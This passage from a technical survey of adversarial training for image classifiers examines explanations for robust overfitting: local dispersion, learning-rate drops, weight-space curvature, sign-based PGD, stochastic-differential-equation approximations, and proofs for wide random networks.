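Freezing $Q_\theta$ removes the feedback, because the new network's updates can't change its data. The new network inherits only the perturbations from the original network, so if it generalises badly, the reason must lie in the perturbed images. This test is more informative than measuring the original network, whose robust test error is by definition its ordinary error on the distribution it induces.

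However, the original network took only a single step on each induced distribution, so the experiment doesn't show that the difficulty of these distributions harmed it. The drop in the learning rate could have caused both the harder perturbations and the fall in robustness. Weight decay could also affect each of them separately. Or overfitting might cause the network to produce perturbations that are hard to learn from, rather than result from them.

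The experiment also uses the training images twice, first to train the checkpoint and then to train the new network. A late checkpoint classifies nearly all its training images correctly under attack but only about half of the test images. Attacking it may therefore push many test images but few training images across a decision boundary. The new network would then be trained on one kind of perturbed image and tested on another, which could raise its error even if neither kind is hard to learn. Training the checkpoint on half of the training images and the new network on the other half would remove this problem.

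### Local dispersion

Tian and Mao explain the growing error by a property of the attack. Take two slightly noisy copies of an image, $x+\rho$ and $x+\rho'$, and perturb both. The local dispersion is the average squared distance between the results:

$$\gamma_\theta(x,y) = \mathbb{E}_{\rho,\rho'}\,\|Q_\theta(x+\rho, y) - Q_\theta(x+\rho', y)\|_2^2.$$

Suppose one copy is in the training set and the other is in the test set. After the attack, the two are still close together if the dispersion is small, but far apart if it is large. With a small dispersion, a network that has learned the training copy should therefore also do well on the test copy.

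Tian's bound makes this precise under three assumptions. Each data point is an unseen anchor point plus a little noise, and it has the anchor's label. Every network in the class has a loss that changes by at most $L$ per unit of change in the input, and no loss exceeds $B$. For $m$ examples drawn from the induced distribution, the largest gap between test and training loss over the whole class then has an expected value of at most

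$$\frac{2L}{\sqrt{m}}\sqrt{\mathbb{E}\,\gamma_\theta} + \frac{2(L\varepsilon\sqrt{d} + B)}{\sqrt{m}},$$

where $d$ is the number of input values and the average of $\gamma_\theta$ is over the anchor points.

The anchors can't be observed, so Tian measured dispersion around CIFAR-10 test images instead, using 250 pairs of Gaussian noise per image. The average dispersion rose during adversarial training and followed a similar curve at noise levels of 0.001, 0.005 and 0.01. It also roughly tracked the error of the newly trained networks. Tian and Mao also report that the perturbations became smaller over training while their directions spread out.

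At the lowest noise level, the dispersion rose from about 0.12 to 0.22. The noise alone would give only $2d\sigma^2 \approx 0.006$, so the attack greatly magnifies small differences between images. Switching about 1.8% of the pixel values between $-\varepsilon$ and $+\varepsilon$ would give a dispersion of 0.22.

This change is too small for the bound to explain the errors. For CIFAR-10, $\varepsilon\sqrt{d}$ is about 1.74, while the square root of the dispersion goes from 0.35 to 0.47. Even if we set $B$ to zero, the bound rises by only 6%, whereas the error on the frozen data rose several times over. The bound also assumes independent draws from the induced distribution, and the training images no longer meet that assumption once the checkpoint has trained on them. The measured correlation between dispersion and error is therefore better evidence than the theorem. Tian says it remains unclear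 why dispersion increases.

### The drop in the learning rate

Wang and colleagues give the clearest evidence that lowering the learning rate sets off the fall. When they trained on CIFAR-10 without lowering it, robust overfitting did not appear before training ended. When they lowered it at different epochs, robust test accuracy began to fall after the drop each time. They tested drops of up to a factor of 20, and larger drops made the overfitting worse.

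They interpret this as a loss of balance between the trainer and the attacker. Before the drop, the trainer can't fit many of the attacker's examples, and robustness stays level. Smaller steps then let the trainer fit fine detail around individual training images, and the attacker can no longer produce as many examples that the trainer can't fit.

They explain the harm using non-robust features, which are patterns that help predict the label but that a small perturbation can reverse. Suppose the attack adds cat-like texture to a training image of a dog, and the network classifies it as a cat. After the drop, the network learns to classify this image as a dog, so it now treats some cat-like texture as evidence for a dog. A new photograph of a cat already contains such texture, so an attacker can change the prediction to "dog" by strengthening that texture, without adding anything dog-like.

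To test the first half of this explanation, Wang and colleagues saved adversarial training examples that fooled the network at epoch 60 and tried them on the network after epoch 150. The later network labelled fewer than 25% of them correctly when the learning rate had not been lowered. It labelled most of them correctly when the rate had been lowered, but the improvement did not carry over to test images.

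The second half predicts a link between opposite mistakes. If the network used to mistake attacked training images of dogs for cats, it should later mistake more attacked test images of cats for dogs. Across pairs of classes, this correlation increased after robustness dropped and stayed near zero when there was no drop. The table of test mistakes by class also became more symmetric, and successfully attacked test images contained fewer features of the class the network mistook them for. A general appeal to overfitting would not make these specific predictions, although mistakes could also become more symmetric because similar classes get confused in both directions.

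The account also depends on the attacker being strong enough to add such features. When Wang and colleagues varied $\varepsilon$ from 0 to 20/255, robust overfitting increased until $\varepsilon$ reached about 10/255 and then decreased. They argue that weak attacks give the network little to memorise, while very strong ones produce examples that it can't fit even with small steps.

"Balance" here does not imply a Nash equilibrium, since none of these experiments tests for one. The experiments show that lowering the learning rate triggers the fall in robustness. The phrase "a stronger trainer" describes this effect but does not explain why smaller steps let a network memorise more.

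### Easy examples or hard ones?

In *Understanding Robust Overfitting of Adversarial Training and Beyond*, Yu, Han and colleagues (2022) found that training on CIFAR-10 without small-loss examples eliminated robust overfitting, while training without large-loss examples still led to a significant fall in robustness on new data. This counts against the idea that memorising hard examples causes the fall, since removing them should then have helped. The paper contrasts its result with the view of Dong and colleagues, who had blamed the large-loss examples.

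However, the two removals were not equivalent. Yu and colleagues excluded small-loss examples from the start of training but large-loss ones only from around epoch 100, because excluding those earlier could make training unstable. Excluding an example whenever its loss is small also limits how closely the network can fit it, since the network stops training on the example once the loss is low and resumes only if the loss rises again.

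The two groups' results may therefore describe different stages of the same process. Yu and colleagues found that the damage came mainly from examples that entered the small-loss range after the learning rate dropped, rather than those already there. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, the network began to correctly label examples that had fooled it over the same period, so an example can be hard at epoch 90 and easy at epoch 150.

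Some conflict remains, because removing large-loss examples at epoch 100 should have removed many of those that the network was about to memorise. But a misclassified example can have a moderate loss and survive the removal. A more direct test would track individual examples through the drop and exclude exactly those that the network had misclassified before it.

### Following the spread of the weights

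A more mathematical account of what smaller steps do comes from Xu and Zhang, in *How Learning Dynamics Drive Adversarially Robust Generalization?*. Random batches make the weights fluctuate, so they describe training at each moment by a distribution $P_t$ over weights, with a mean and a covariance. A PAC-Bayesian bound compares this distribution with a prior $P_0$ chosen without looking at the data. With high probability,

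$$\mathbb{E}_{\theta \sim P_t}[R_{\text{new}}(\theta)] \le \mathbb{E}_{\theta \sim P_t}[R(\theta)] + \frac{1}{b}\,\mathrm{KL}(P_t\,\|\,P_0) + \text{constant}.$$

Here $R_{\text{new}}$ is the expected robust loss on new data, $R$ is the robust loss on the training data, and $b$ is a positive number fixed in advance. The Kullback–Leibler divergence KL measures how far $P_t$ is from the prior. Xu and Zhang assume that $P_t$ and the prior are both Gaussian and approximate the robust loss by a quadratic function around a reference point.

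The covariance is easiest to follow in one direction of weight space and without momentum, the common practice of carrying part of each step over into the next. Let $u$ be the distance from the minimum in that direction, $\lambda$ the curvature of the loss and $\xi$ the gradient noise, with variance $\gamma$. One update is

$$u_{t+1} = (1 - \eta\lambda)\,u_t - \eta\,\xi_t.$$

If the variance $\sigma^2$ of $u$ has settled, it must satisfy $\sigma^2 = (1-\eta\lambda)^2\sigma^2 + \eta^2\gamma$. Solving this gives the amount that the fluctuations add to the loss:

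$$\frac{\lambda\sigma^2}{2} = \frac{\eta\gamma}{2(2-\eta\lambda)}.$$

The solution exists only if $\lambda < 2/\eta$, because at higher curvature each step overshoots by more than the last. With momentum $\kappa$, the limit becomes $2(1+\kappa)/\eta$. Xu and Zhang used $\kappa = 0.9$ and learning rates of 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001, which allow curvatures of up to 38, 380 and 3,800. Lowering the learning rate therefore lets training stay stable in sharper regions of the loss, where the network may fit examples that it couldn't fit before.

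Xu and Zhang use this to explain why robust test accuracy jumps after a drop in $\eta$ and then declines. Dividing $\eta$ by ten cuts the fluctuation term to roughly a tenth almost at once, because curvature and gradient noise change more slowly. Continued training raises both, so the term grows again. For an 18-layer network on CIFAR-10, the largest curvatures rose about fourfold and the gradient noise about twofold between epochs 100 and 150. In ordinary training, both fell to nearly zero after the second drop in $\eta$.

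To follow the whole covariance over time, they treat curvature and noise as constant within short windows and update the mean and covariance from one window to the next. They estimate only the 20 directions of highest curvature, since the full Hessian is too large to compute. They hold each perturbation fixed when differentiating twice with respect to the weights, so the estimate leaves out the extra curvature from the attacker's response, derived for smooth losses in the section on Danskin's theorem.

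The measurements support a link between sharpness and robust overfitting, but the bound explains less than Xu and Zhang suggest. In the formula above, curvature affects the fluctuation term only through the denominator. Raising $\lambda$ from 1% to 4% of its limit increases the term by about 3%, and raising it from 10% to 40% increases it by 50%. Unless the curvature is near its limit, most of the term's growth must come from the noise.

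The fluctuation term is part of the average training loss on the right-hand side of the bound, so it can't by itself explain a widening gap between training and test loss. The KL term would have to explain that, but Xu and Zhang find that the part of it they track most closely, the log-determinant of the covariance, stays roughly constant between drops. Other parts, such as the length of the mean weight vector, may behave differently. The fluctuation term also shrank sharply at the second drop, at epoch 150, yet robust test accuracy fell further in the final stage.

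All of this concerns networks of ordinary size. For extremely wide ones, the neural tangent kernel provides a separate account of robust overfitting.

### Does the sign function in PGD cause it?

Tian's second account is based on stability. Suppose we train a network twice with the same random choices, on data sets that differ in one example. If the two final networks have nearly the same loss on every input, no single example had much influence, and the average gap between training and test loss must be small.

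Adversarial training can magnify the effect of the one differing example. It makes the two sets of weights differ slightly, so the attack perturbs the shared examples differently in the two runs. The different perturbations then push the weights further apart. How much this matters depends on how strongly the attack reacts to a change in the weights, which Tian calls its expansiveness:

$$q_c = \sup_{(x,y)}\ \sup_{\|\theta-\theta'\|>c} \frac{\|Q_\theta(x,y) - Q_{\theta'}(x,y)\|}{\|\theta - \theta'\|}.$$

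Local dispersion compares nearby inputs under the same weights, while expansiveness compares different weights on the same input. Tian leaves the relation between the two to future work.

The threshold $c$ is necessary because PGD uses the sign of the gradient. In the two-weight example from the first section, a change in the second weight from −0.001 to +0.001 moves a perturbation coordinate by 0.2, a hundred times as far. For a smaller crossing the ratio is larger still, without limit. If PGD instead applies a function whose slope is at most $s$ to each entry of the gradient, then

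$$q_c \le \alpha s G_\theta\,(1 + \mu + \dots + \mu^{K-1}), \qquad \mu = 1 + \alpha s G_x,$$

for $K$ attack steps of length $\alpha$. The constants $G_\theta$ and $G_x$ limit how fast the input gradient changes with the weights and with the input. Each attack step adds a difference caused by the weights and magnifies the differences from earlier steps.

With $n$ training examples and $T$ updates, the distance between the two final weight vectors is on average at most

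$$\frac{2L_\theta}{n\beta}\sum_{t=0}^{T}\left(2 + \frac{q_c\,\Gamma}{\beta}\right)^t.$$

$L_\theta$ bounds how fast the loss changes with the weights, and $\beta$ and $\Gamma$ bound how fast the weight gradient changes with the weights and the input, respectively. The result assumes learning rates of at most $1/\beta$ and an attack that depends only on the current weights, so training that stores its perturbations needs a separate analysis.

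For networks, the bound quickly becomes useless. Even with no expansiveness, the sum exceeds 50,000, the number of CIFAR-10 training images, after 15 updates, and a single epoch with batches of 128 has 391 updates. The learning rate enters the bound only through the initial condition, so the bound doesn't explain why robustness starts to fall when the learning rate drops.

The experiments are more informative than the bound. Tian replaced $\mathrm{sign}(g)$ in the training attack with $\tanh(\gamma g)$, where $\gamma$ now sets how steeply the function rises around zero. At $\gamma = 10^5$ this is almost the sign function, and the test error rose as usual after the first drop in the learning rate. At $\gamma = 10$ the test error didn't rise, and the gap between training and test error stayed smaller. The gap also stayed small when the attack used the raw gradient.

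But training on the smoother attacks gave little protection against ordinary PGD, even on the training images. Lowering $\gamma$ makes the attack weaker as well as smoother. For example, if an entry of the gradient is 0.01 and $\gamma = 10$, each step is a tenth of its normal length, so ten steps of nominal size 2/255 move the pixel by about 2/255 in total, a quarter of the usual limit. The gap may therefore be smaller for the same reason that robust overfitting is absent at small $\varepsilon$.

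Tian also tried attack steps derived from different $\ell^p$ norms, the same family that Mehouachi and Jabari use to prevent catastrophic overfitting. With $p = 2$, the step follows the normalised gradient without using the sign function, yet the test error still rose late in training. Nearly all the attacks with $p \ge 1.3$ produced gaps above 30 percentage points. So the sign function isn't necessary for robust overfitting. Tian argues that the whole family is sensitive to small changes in the gradient. This is plausible because normalising a very small gradient magnifies any change in its direction.

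### Which interventions separate the accounts?

Every account gives a reason why early stopping helps. It ends training before dispersion has risen, before the network has memorised many perturbed examples, or before curvature and noise have grown, and it keeps $T$ small in the stability bound. Yu and colleagues cite Rice and colleagues' finding that conventional remedies for overfitting, such as regularisation and data augmentation, did not improve on early stopping.

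Other interventions distinguish the explanations better. Wang and colleagues report the following accuracies under AutoAttack for an 18-layer network on CIFAR-10. The middle column shows the accuracy that early stopping would achieve if the stopping point were chosen by accuracy against PGD on validation images.

| Training method | Best saved weights | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| PGD | 47.51% | 42.31% |
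| Weight averaging | 49.89% | 43.83% |
| Weight averaging and distillation | 49.82% | 49.37% |
| Adversarial weight perturbation | 50.09% | 49.85% |
| Minimum-loss constraint with weight perturbation | 50.70% | 50.32% |
| ReBAT | 51.13% | 51.22% |
| ReBAT++ | 51.49% | 51.39% |

Weight averaging is a good test of how much the fluctuations matter, because averaging over recent updates should cancel much of the random movement. It improved the best result by more than two points, but at the end of training the averaged network was only 1.5 points more robust than the ordinary one. This suggests that the centre of the weight distribution had moved to less robust weights, and that random movement around it was a minor part of the problem. Distillation, which trains the network to match the output probabilities of another network, prevented most of the fall when combined with averaging. It softens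 the labels, so training pushes the network less strongly to fit each perturbed example with full confidence.

Adversarial weight perturbation targets sharpness directly. Before each update, it moves the weights slightly in a direction that raises the loss and computes the gradient there. Its success fits Xu and Zhang's account, as they found that it lowers curvature and gradient noise. It also fits Wang and colleagues' account, since a flatter loss makes it harder to fit fine detail around individual images. Xu and Zhang warn that the method may flatten the loss too much, because its training loss stays high and they argue that a low robust loss requires high curvature in some directions. Yu and colleagues' minimum-loss constraint perturbs the weights only for examples whose loss has become too small.

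Wang and colleagues designed ReBAT to weaken the trainer by using a smaller drop in the learning rate and penalising disagreement between the current network and its weight average. ReBAT++ also strengthens the attacker after the drop, by training with a larger $\varepsilon$ than the test uses. The stronger attack lowered accuracy on unperturbed images from 81.9% to 78.9% at the end of training and raised robust accuracy slightly. Long training is not harmful in itself. When they combined ReBAT with CutMix, which pastes part of one image into another, extending training from 200 to 500 epochs increased final robust accuracy from 50.2% to 51.3%.

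Tian's two upper bounds on the gap both increase with $\varepsilon$, but Wang and colleagues found that raising $\varepsilon$ after the drop in robustness reduced robust overfitting. This doesn't refute the bounds, since the true gap may lie far below them. But it does mean that a large expansiveness or dispersion isn't enough to predict when robustness will fall.

To compare smoother attacks with ordinary PGD at equal strength, one could lengthen the steps of the $\tanh$ attack until it raises the training loss as much as PGD does, then check whether robustness still falls less late in training. If it does, the attack's sensitivity to the weights probably matters apart from its strength. If the larger fall returns, the smoother attack had helped only by leaving the network less to memorise.

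## What do approximations of the attack reveal?

There is no formula for the worst perturbation of a neural network, but there can be one for an approximate attack. We can expand the attack in powers of its step length, or replace the loss around each image with a quadratic function, which lets us sum the attack's steps exactly. Either way, the perturbation $\delta$ becomes an explicit function of the weights and the data. Substituting it into the weight update gives an equation in the weights alone, which we can compare term by term with the update for ordinary training.

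### A few small gradient steps

*An SDE Framework for Adversarial Training, with Convergence and Robustness Analysis* (Gu and Guo, 2021) expands the attack in its step length. The attack starts at $\delta = 0$ and takes $K$ steps along the input gradient, without the sign function. The steps use the same learning rate $\eta$ as the weight update.

Consider a batch with one example. The first attack step gives $\delta = \eta\nabla_x\ell$. The next step starts only a distance of order $\eta$ away, so the gradient there differs by order $\eta$ and the step by order $\eta^2$. After $K$ steps,

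$$\delta_K = K\eta\,\nabla_x\ell + O(\eta^2).$$

At the perturbed input, the weight gradient is approximately $\nabla_\theta\ell + C^\top\delta_K$, where $C$ again holds the mixed second derivatives. Since $C^\top\nabla_x\ell$ is the weight gradient of $\frac{1}{2}\|\nabla_x\ell\|^2$, the update becomes

$$\theta_{t+1} \approx \theta_t - \eta\,\nabla_\theta\left[\ell + \frac{K\eta}{2}\|\nabla_x\ell\|^2\right].$$

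To this order, adversarial training is ordinary training with a penalty on the loss's sensitivity to its input. The attack raises the loss by $K\eta\|\nabla_x\ell\|^2$, but the penalty is only half that because the weight update doesn't differentiate through the attack.

For a batch of $B$ examples, Gu and Guo average the input gradients and move every example by the same $\delta$. The penalty is then $\frac{K\eta}{2}\|\bar g\|^2$, where $\bar g$ is the batch average of the input gradients. Write $F$ for the expected loss on unperturbed data, $D$ for the expected input gradient and $S$ for the expected value of $\|\nabla_x\ell\|^2$. Averaged over random batches,

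$$\mathbb{E}\|\bar g\|^2 = \|D\|^2 + \frac{S - \|D\|^2}{B}.$$

### The stochastic differential equation

Gu and Guo then approximate the sequence of weights by a continuous random path $\Theta$, with each weight update taking $\eta$ units of time. They choose the path so that its movement over one update has the same mean and covariance as the real update, up to errors of order $\eta^3$. With $G = F + \frac{K\eta}{2B}(S - \|D\|^2)$, the result is

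$$d\Theta = -\nabla\left[G + \frac{K\eta}{2}\|D\|^2 + \frac{\eta}{4}\|\nabla G\|^2\right]dt + \sqrt{\frac{\eta}{B}}\;\Sigma(\Theta)^{1/2}\,dW.$$

Here $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the weight gradients across examples, and $W$ is Brownian motion, which models the randomness of the batches. The term in $\|\nabla G\|^2$ corrects for replacing finite steps with a continuous path. Setting $K = 0$ gives the corresponding equation for ordinary training.

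The equation represents the feedback only as a modified loss. Apart from the noise, the weights move downhill on one fixed function, so they can't cycle as they did in the games in the earlier section. Gu and Guo think the term in $S$ explains robustness, because training lowers the expected loss and its sensitivity together.

That explanation depends on the attack's setup. The min-max objective gives each example its own perturbation, but the algorithm shares one across the batch. In logistic regression, the input gradients of the two classes point in opposite directions, so they largely cancel in a balanced batch. With individual perturbations, the penalty on $S$ would have weight $K\eta/2$ at any batch size. Sharing one perturbation reduces the weight to $K\eta/(2B)$, which is 128 times smaller for a batch of 128.

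Using a single learning rate $\eta$ for both the weights and the attack also makes the attack vanish as $\eta$ shrinks, whereas in practice lowering the learning rate doesn't change the attack's strength. If the attack had its own step length $\alpha$, the penalty's weight would be $K\alpha/2$ for individual perturbations and would not depend on $\eta$.

Finally, Gu and Guo replace the limit $\varepsilon$ with a penalty on large perturbations, which they subtract from the attacker's objective. The penalty has zero slope at $\delta = 0$, so it affects the perturbation only at order $\eta^2$ and drops out of the equation. The equation therefore contains neither $\varepsilon$ nor the strength of the penalty, and can't describe how training depends on either.

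### How accurate is the equation?

For a fixed time $T$ and a smooth test function $f$, Gu and Guo prove that

$$\max_{t \le T/\eta}\left|\mathbb{E}f(\theta_t) - \mathbb{E}f(\Theta_{t\eta})\right| \le c\,\eta^2,$$

where $c$ does not depend on $\eta$. The bound compares averages over many runs, not individual paths. An error of order $\eta$ would have been too large to be useful here, because the attack itself changes the equation only at order $\eta$.

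In a test on a quadratic loss with a random 10-by-10 matrix, averaged over 100,000 runs, the error shrank like $\eta^{2.08}$, close to the predicted $\eta^2$. But $c$ may depend on $T$, and the proof bounds the size of the weights by a quantity that grows exponentially with $T$. At a learning rate of 0.1, 100 epochs on CIFAR-10 with batches of 128 correspond to $T = 3{,}910$, so the guarantee may be too weak to be useful for a full training run.

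Gu and Guo also prove that the equation has a unique invariant measure, a distribution over weights that stays the same once training reaches it. From any starting point, the distribution of $\Theta$ approaches this measure exponentially fast. The theorem makes three demanding assumptions:

- The loss has three continuous derivatives, and the drift and noise in the equation change at a limited rate. ReLU networks don't meet the first condition.
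- When the weights are large, the drift pulls them back towards the origin. In the two-weight logistic example, the weights instead grow without limit. Gu and Guo point out that a penalty on squared weights can supply the pull.
- Gradient noise acts in every direction of weight space and never fades. With $N$ training examples, the covariance $\Sigma$ has rank at most $N-1$, so this fails for any network with more weights than training examples. The noise also disappears if every example's gradient approaches zero.

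Even where these assumptions hold, individual runs keep fluctuating, and the theorem doesn't show that the typical weights are robust. The theorem also applies to the equation rather than the original algorithm, and the error bound between the two covers only a fixed $T$, so these results together don't prove that the algorithm converges.

In the experiments, the perturbations sometimes helped optimisation. With the loss $\frac{1}{2}(\theta - x)^\top A(\theta - x)$, the attack pushes the data away from $\theta$, which lengthens the next step towards the data. Along an eigenvector of $A$ with eigenvalue $a$, the average weight decays at rate $a + (K + \frac{1}{2})\eta a^2$, compared with $a + \frac{1}{2}\eta a^2$ for ordinary training.

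Gu and Guo tested the claim about robustness on a logistic regression with five inputs. Across 50 random starts, $S$ kept falling under adversarial training, but under ordinary training it fell and then rose. Accuracy on unperturbed data was about 78% with adversarial training and 84% without. They measured sensitivity but not accuracy under attack. With their settings ($K = 5$, $\eta = 0.005$, $B = 10$), the penalties on $S$ and $\|D\|^2$ have weights of only 0.00125 and 0.01125. Such small penalties seem unlikely to lower accuracy by six points unless the input gradients were large.

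They also used the equation to choose a learning rate for linear regression. The best schedule keeps the maximum rate while the loss is high and may lower it once gradient noise dominates. But this schedule minimises the loss on unperturbed data, so it doesn't address the fall in robustness that often follows a drop in the learning rate.

### Many steps on a quadratic loss

The expansion above treats the input gradient as constant during the attack. Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Clarifying the Behavior and the Difficulty of Adversarial Training*, include the curvature of the loss, so that later steps can differ from earlier ones. If $H$ is the Hessian of the loss in the input, a gradient step of length $\alpha$ is

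$$\delta_{k+1} = \delta_k + \alpha(\nabla_x\ell + H\delta_k).$$

Along an eigenvector of $H$ with eigenvalue $\lambda$, let $c_k$ be the component of the perturbation and $\gamma$ the component of the initial gradient. Then $c_{k+1} = (1+\alpha\lambda)c_k + \alpha\gamma$. Starting from zero and summing the geometric series over $m$ steps gives

$$c_m = \frac{(1+\alpha\lambda)^m - 1}{\lambda}\,\gamma.$$

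With $\alpha = 0.1$ and $m = 10$, the attack multiplies the gradient component by 11.3 if $\lambda = 5$ and by 1.6 if $\lambda = 1$. The first-order expansion gives a factor of $m\alpha = 1$ in both cases. Repeated steps therefore turn the perturbation towards the directions in which the loss curves upwards most.

### Do a few examples dominate training?

To find the effect on the weights, Cheng and colleagues consider a ReLU network with two classes and assume that the attack switches no ReLU on or off. The network's score $z$ is then linear in the input. Let $p$ be the probability that the network gives to the wrong class. The input gradient has length $p\|\nabla_x z\|$ and lies along the only eigenvector of $H$ with a non-zero eigenvalue, which is

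$$\lambda = p(1-p)\|\nabla_x z\|^2.$$

The attack multiplies the input gradient by $(1+\alpha\lambda)^m$, which approaches $e^{\alpha m\lambda}$ for many tiny steps. The loss gradient at the output of each linear layer grows by the same factor. Since a layer's weight gradient is the product of this output gradient and the layer's input, the example's contribution to the weight update grows too. With the numbers above, the factor is 58 for $\lambda = 5$ and 2.6 for $\lambda = 1$. Cheng and colleagues conclude that a few examples with low-confidence predictions and large gradients have an exponentially greater influence on training. They also find that adversarial training tends to shrink the gradient of the score, which agrees with Gu and Guo's sensitivity penalty.

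However, the quadratic approximation exaggerates this influence. Since $p$ can't exceed 1, the true input gradient can grow by a factor of at most $1/p$, so it can at most double for an undecided example with $p = 0.5$. The table shows the multiplier on the initial gradient after the same ten steps, and includes a case that uses the actual logistic loss, starting from $p = 0.5$.

| $\lambda$ at the start | First-order expansion | Quadratic loss | Logistic loss |
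|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.6 | 1.5 |
| 5 | 1.0 | 11.3 | 1.8 |

At $\lambda = 5$, the simpler expansion is more accurate. Growth can be large for an example that starts with a small $p$ and a large $\|\nabla_x z\|$, but it stops once the attack has made the network confident in the wrong class.

Cheng and colleagues tested their formula on sixteen ReLU networks that they trained adversarially on MNIST. Its predictions of training's effect on the score's gradient had an average relative error of 9.7%. This is a close fit, but it doesn't establish that growth stays exponential under stronger attacks.

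They also trained two larger image networks, AlexNet and VGG-11, on MNIST with PGD. Examples with larger estimated values of $\alpha m\lambda$ usually changed the weight gradient more. The average change over all examples pointed in a similar direction to the changes from those few examples. This second result adds little to the first, because the longest vectors in an average have the most influence on its direction.

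### Does the attack make the weights oscillate?

Cheng and colleagues argue that adversarial training strengthens the effect of the loss's curvature with respect to the weights, which makes the weights more likely to oscillate. For the weights attached to input $i$ of a linear layer, they isolate a term in the loss whose curvature is $\delta_i^2 H_h$, where $H_h$ holds the second derivatives of the loss with respect to the layer's outputs. They acknowledge that this doesn't directly prove the largest eigenvalue of the weight Hessian increases.

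Their term is also only part of the curvature, which for these weights is $(x_i+\delta_i)^2 H_h$ with the perturbation held fixed. At $\varepsilon = 8/255$, $\delta_i^2$ is at most 0.001. For a pixel with value 0.5, the cross term $2x_i\delta_i$ can be as large as 0.031, but it can have either sign. $H_h$ itself may have a bigger effect, since it is proportional to $p(1-p)$ in the two-class model. If an attack raises $p$ from 0.01 to 0.5, this factor grows about 25-fold. Attacks may therefore increase curvature, as Cheng and colleagues claim, but mainly by making confident predictions uncertain.

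One test was to update each layer of AlexNet and VGG-11 using an MNIST image and, separately, its adversarial version, then measure how much the weight gradient changed per unit of weight change. This ratio was usually much larger for the adversarial version. It estimates curvature along one update, but doesn't show that the weights go on to oscillate.

*On the Loss Landscape of Adversarial Training* (Liu et al., 2020) provides independent evidence. It links larger perturbation limits to sharper minima, partly by estimating the 20 largest eigenvalues of the weight Hessian for CIFAR-10 models trained with different limits. Liu and colleagues also shifted a model's weights slightly in opposite directions and compared the perturbations produced at the two points. The perturbations were almost the same in some cases, but their cosine similarity was much lower in others. Neither smooth approximation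 includes such abrupt changes, which could also make the weights oscillate.

### Where the approximations fail

In the standard attack, perturbations soon reach the size limit. With Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 settings, if the gradient at a pixel keeps the same sign, the pixel's perturbation reaches $\varepsilon = 8$ after four steps of size 2, and the remaining three steps don't change it. Under both formulas for $\delta$, it would keep changing.

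The limit also weakens the argument about influential examples. In the two-class quadratic model, a perturbation of fixed length $r$ along the gradient multiplies the gradient by

$$1 + r(1-p)\|\nabla_x z\|,$$

which grows linearly with $\|\nabla_x z\|$ instead of exponentially. For $r = 1$ and $p = 0.5$, the factors of 58 and 2.6 become 3.2 and 2. Cheng and colleagues likewise conclude that normalised perturbations reduce the imbalance between examples.

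Steps based on the sign of the gradient lead to a different penalty. If no sign changes during the attack, $K$ steps of length $\alpha$ give $\delta = K\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x\ell)$, and the first-order penalty is $K\alpha\|\nabla_x\ell\|_1$. This penalty has no factor of one half, because small weight changes don't change the signs. When a sign flips, the slope of the penalty jumps, which violates the smoothness assumptions behind the stochastic equation. Sign steps also remove the growth along eigenvectors, since every step moves a pixel the same distance regardless of the size of its gradient.

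Fixing the on-off states of the ReLUs also excludes the downward bend in the loss that makes FGSM fail in catastrophic overfitting.

Large learning rates invalidate the stochastic equation even without an attack. For a quadratic loss with curvature $\lambda$ in one weight and no noise, if $\eta\lambda = 1.9$, each real update multiplies the distance from the minimum by $1 - 1.9 = -0.9$, so the weight jumps from side to side and settles slowly. The equation instead multiplies the distance by $e^{-(1.9 + 1.9^2/2)} \approx 0.025$, so the weight approaches the minimum rapidly from one side. If $\eta\lambda = 2.1$, the real updates diverge, but the equation predicts even faster convergence. The equation therefore can't be used to test whether adversarial training causes the oscillations that Cheng and colleagues expect.

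## What can be proved for neural networks?

Proofs about the adversarial training of neural networks have to simplify the problem because there is no formula for the worst perturbation. Some proofs fix the weights at their random initial values. Others assume the network is so wide that it behaves almost linearly in its weights. A few cover networks that learn new features, but only on artificial data.

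### Attacks on random weights

Deng, He and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Understanding the Dynamics of the First-Order Adversaries*, studied the attack at the very start of training. Their network has $d$ inputs and one hidden layer of $m$ units:

$$f(x) = \frac{1}{\sqrt m}\sum_{r=1}^m a_r \ln(1+e^{w_r\cdot x}).$$

Each $a_r$ is $+1$ or $-1$ at random, and the entries of each weight vector $w_r$ come from a Gaussian with variance $1/d$. The loss is $(y - f(x+\delta))^2$, and the limit on the size of $\delta$ uses the Euclidean norm. At each step, PGD adds $\alpha$ times the input gradient, without taking its sign.

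If $m$ is at least of order $d^{5/2}$, and $\varepsilon$ and $\alpha$ are small enough, then with high probability PGD comes within $O(\sqrt\alpha)$ of a local maximum in $O(1/\alpha^2)$ steps.

1. Inside the allowed ball, the input gradient never vanishes. The network's gradient is a sum of many small random vectors, and for small inputs its length is about 1/2 at every point. Each step therefore raises the loss until the attack reaches the boundary.
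2. On the boundary, the projection cancels the outward part of each step, so only movement along the surface counts. The points where this movement stops are local maxima or minima of the loss, never saddle points.
3. From a random start, the attack avoids the minima, because the gradient has nearly the same direction throughout a small ball.

For small enough $\varepsilon$ there is only one local maximum, so PGD finds the worst perturbation. But the required width, $d^{5/2}$ before any constant factor, is about 17 million units for MNIST's 784 pixels.

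Deng and colleagues also found that attacks are easier when all inputs, and $\varepsilon$ with them, are scaled down. They tested this on MNIST with a convolutional network, starting PGD at points where the loss was lowest. At an input scale of 0.1, PGD easily escaped these points even when the perturbation limit was ten times the typical length of an input. At a much larger scale, it struggled to escape even when the limit was a thousandth of that length. At least in the two-layer model, scaling down helps the attack because small inputs keep the network almost linear, and a linear function is easy to attack.

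The proof doesn't extend to weights that change during training. It uses the fact that the weights are Gaussian and independent of the input to estimate the input gradient at every point of the ball. After a few updates, the weights depend on the training examples and on the perturbations found for them. Attack steps also shrink as the loss falls, because the input gradient is proportional to the error $f - y$. An error of 0.01 makes each step a hundredth as long as an error of 1 does. Deng and colleagues expect the interaction between weights and perturbations to complicate the landscape, and they warn of cycles. At input scale 0.1, escape was still easy after a few epochs of adversarial training but much harder after many.

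In deep networks, the perturbation depends on the weights of every layer at once. Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki, in *Adversarial Training from Mean Field Perspective*, explain that mean-field theory, which treats the activations of wide random networks as Gaussian, had no way to handle this dependence. They avoid it by replacing the attack with an upper bound. A ReLU network is linear between kinks, so a perturbation can change its output by at most $\varepsilon$ times the greatest factor by which any of these linear pieces stretches its input. With a Euclidean limit on the input, the largest change in any one output is at most

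$$\varepsilon\,\omega^{L/2},$$

where $L$ is the number of layers and $\omega$ is half the typical sum of squared weights entering a unit. At $\omega = 1$ the bound is $\varepsilon$ at any depth. At $\omega = 1.1$ and 50 layers it is about $10.8\,\varepsilon$.

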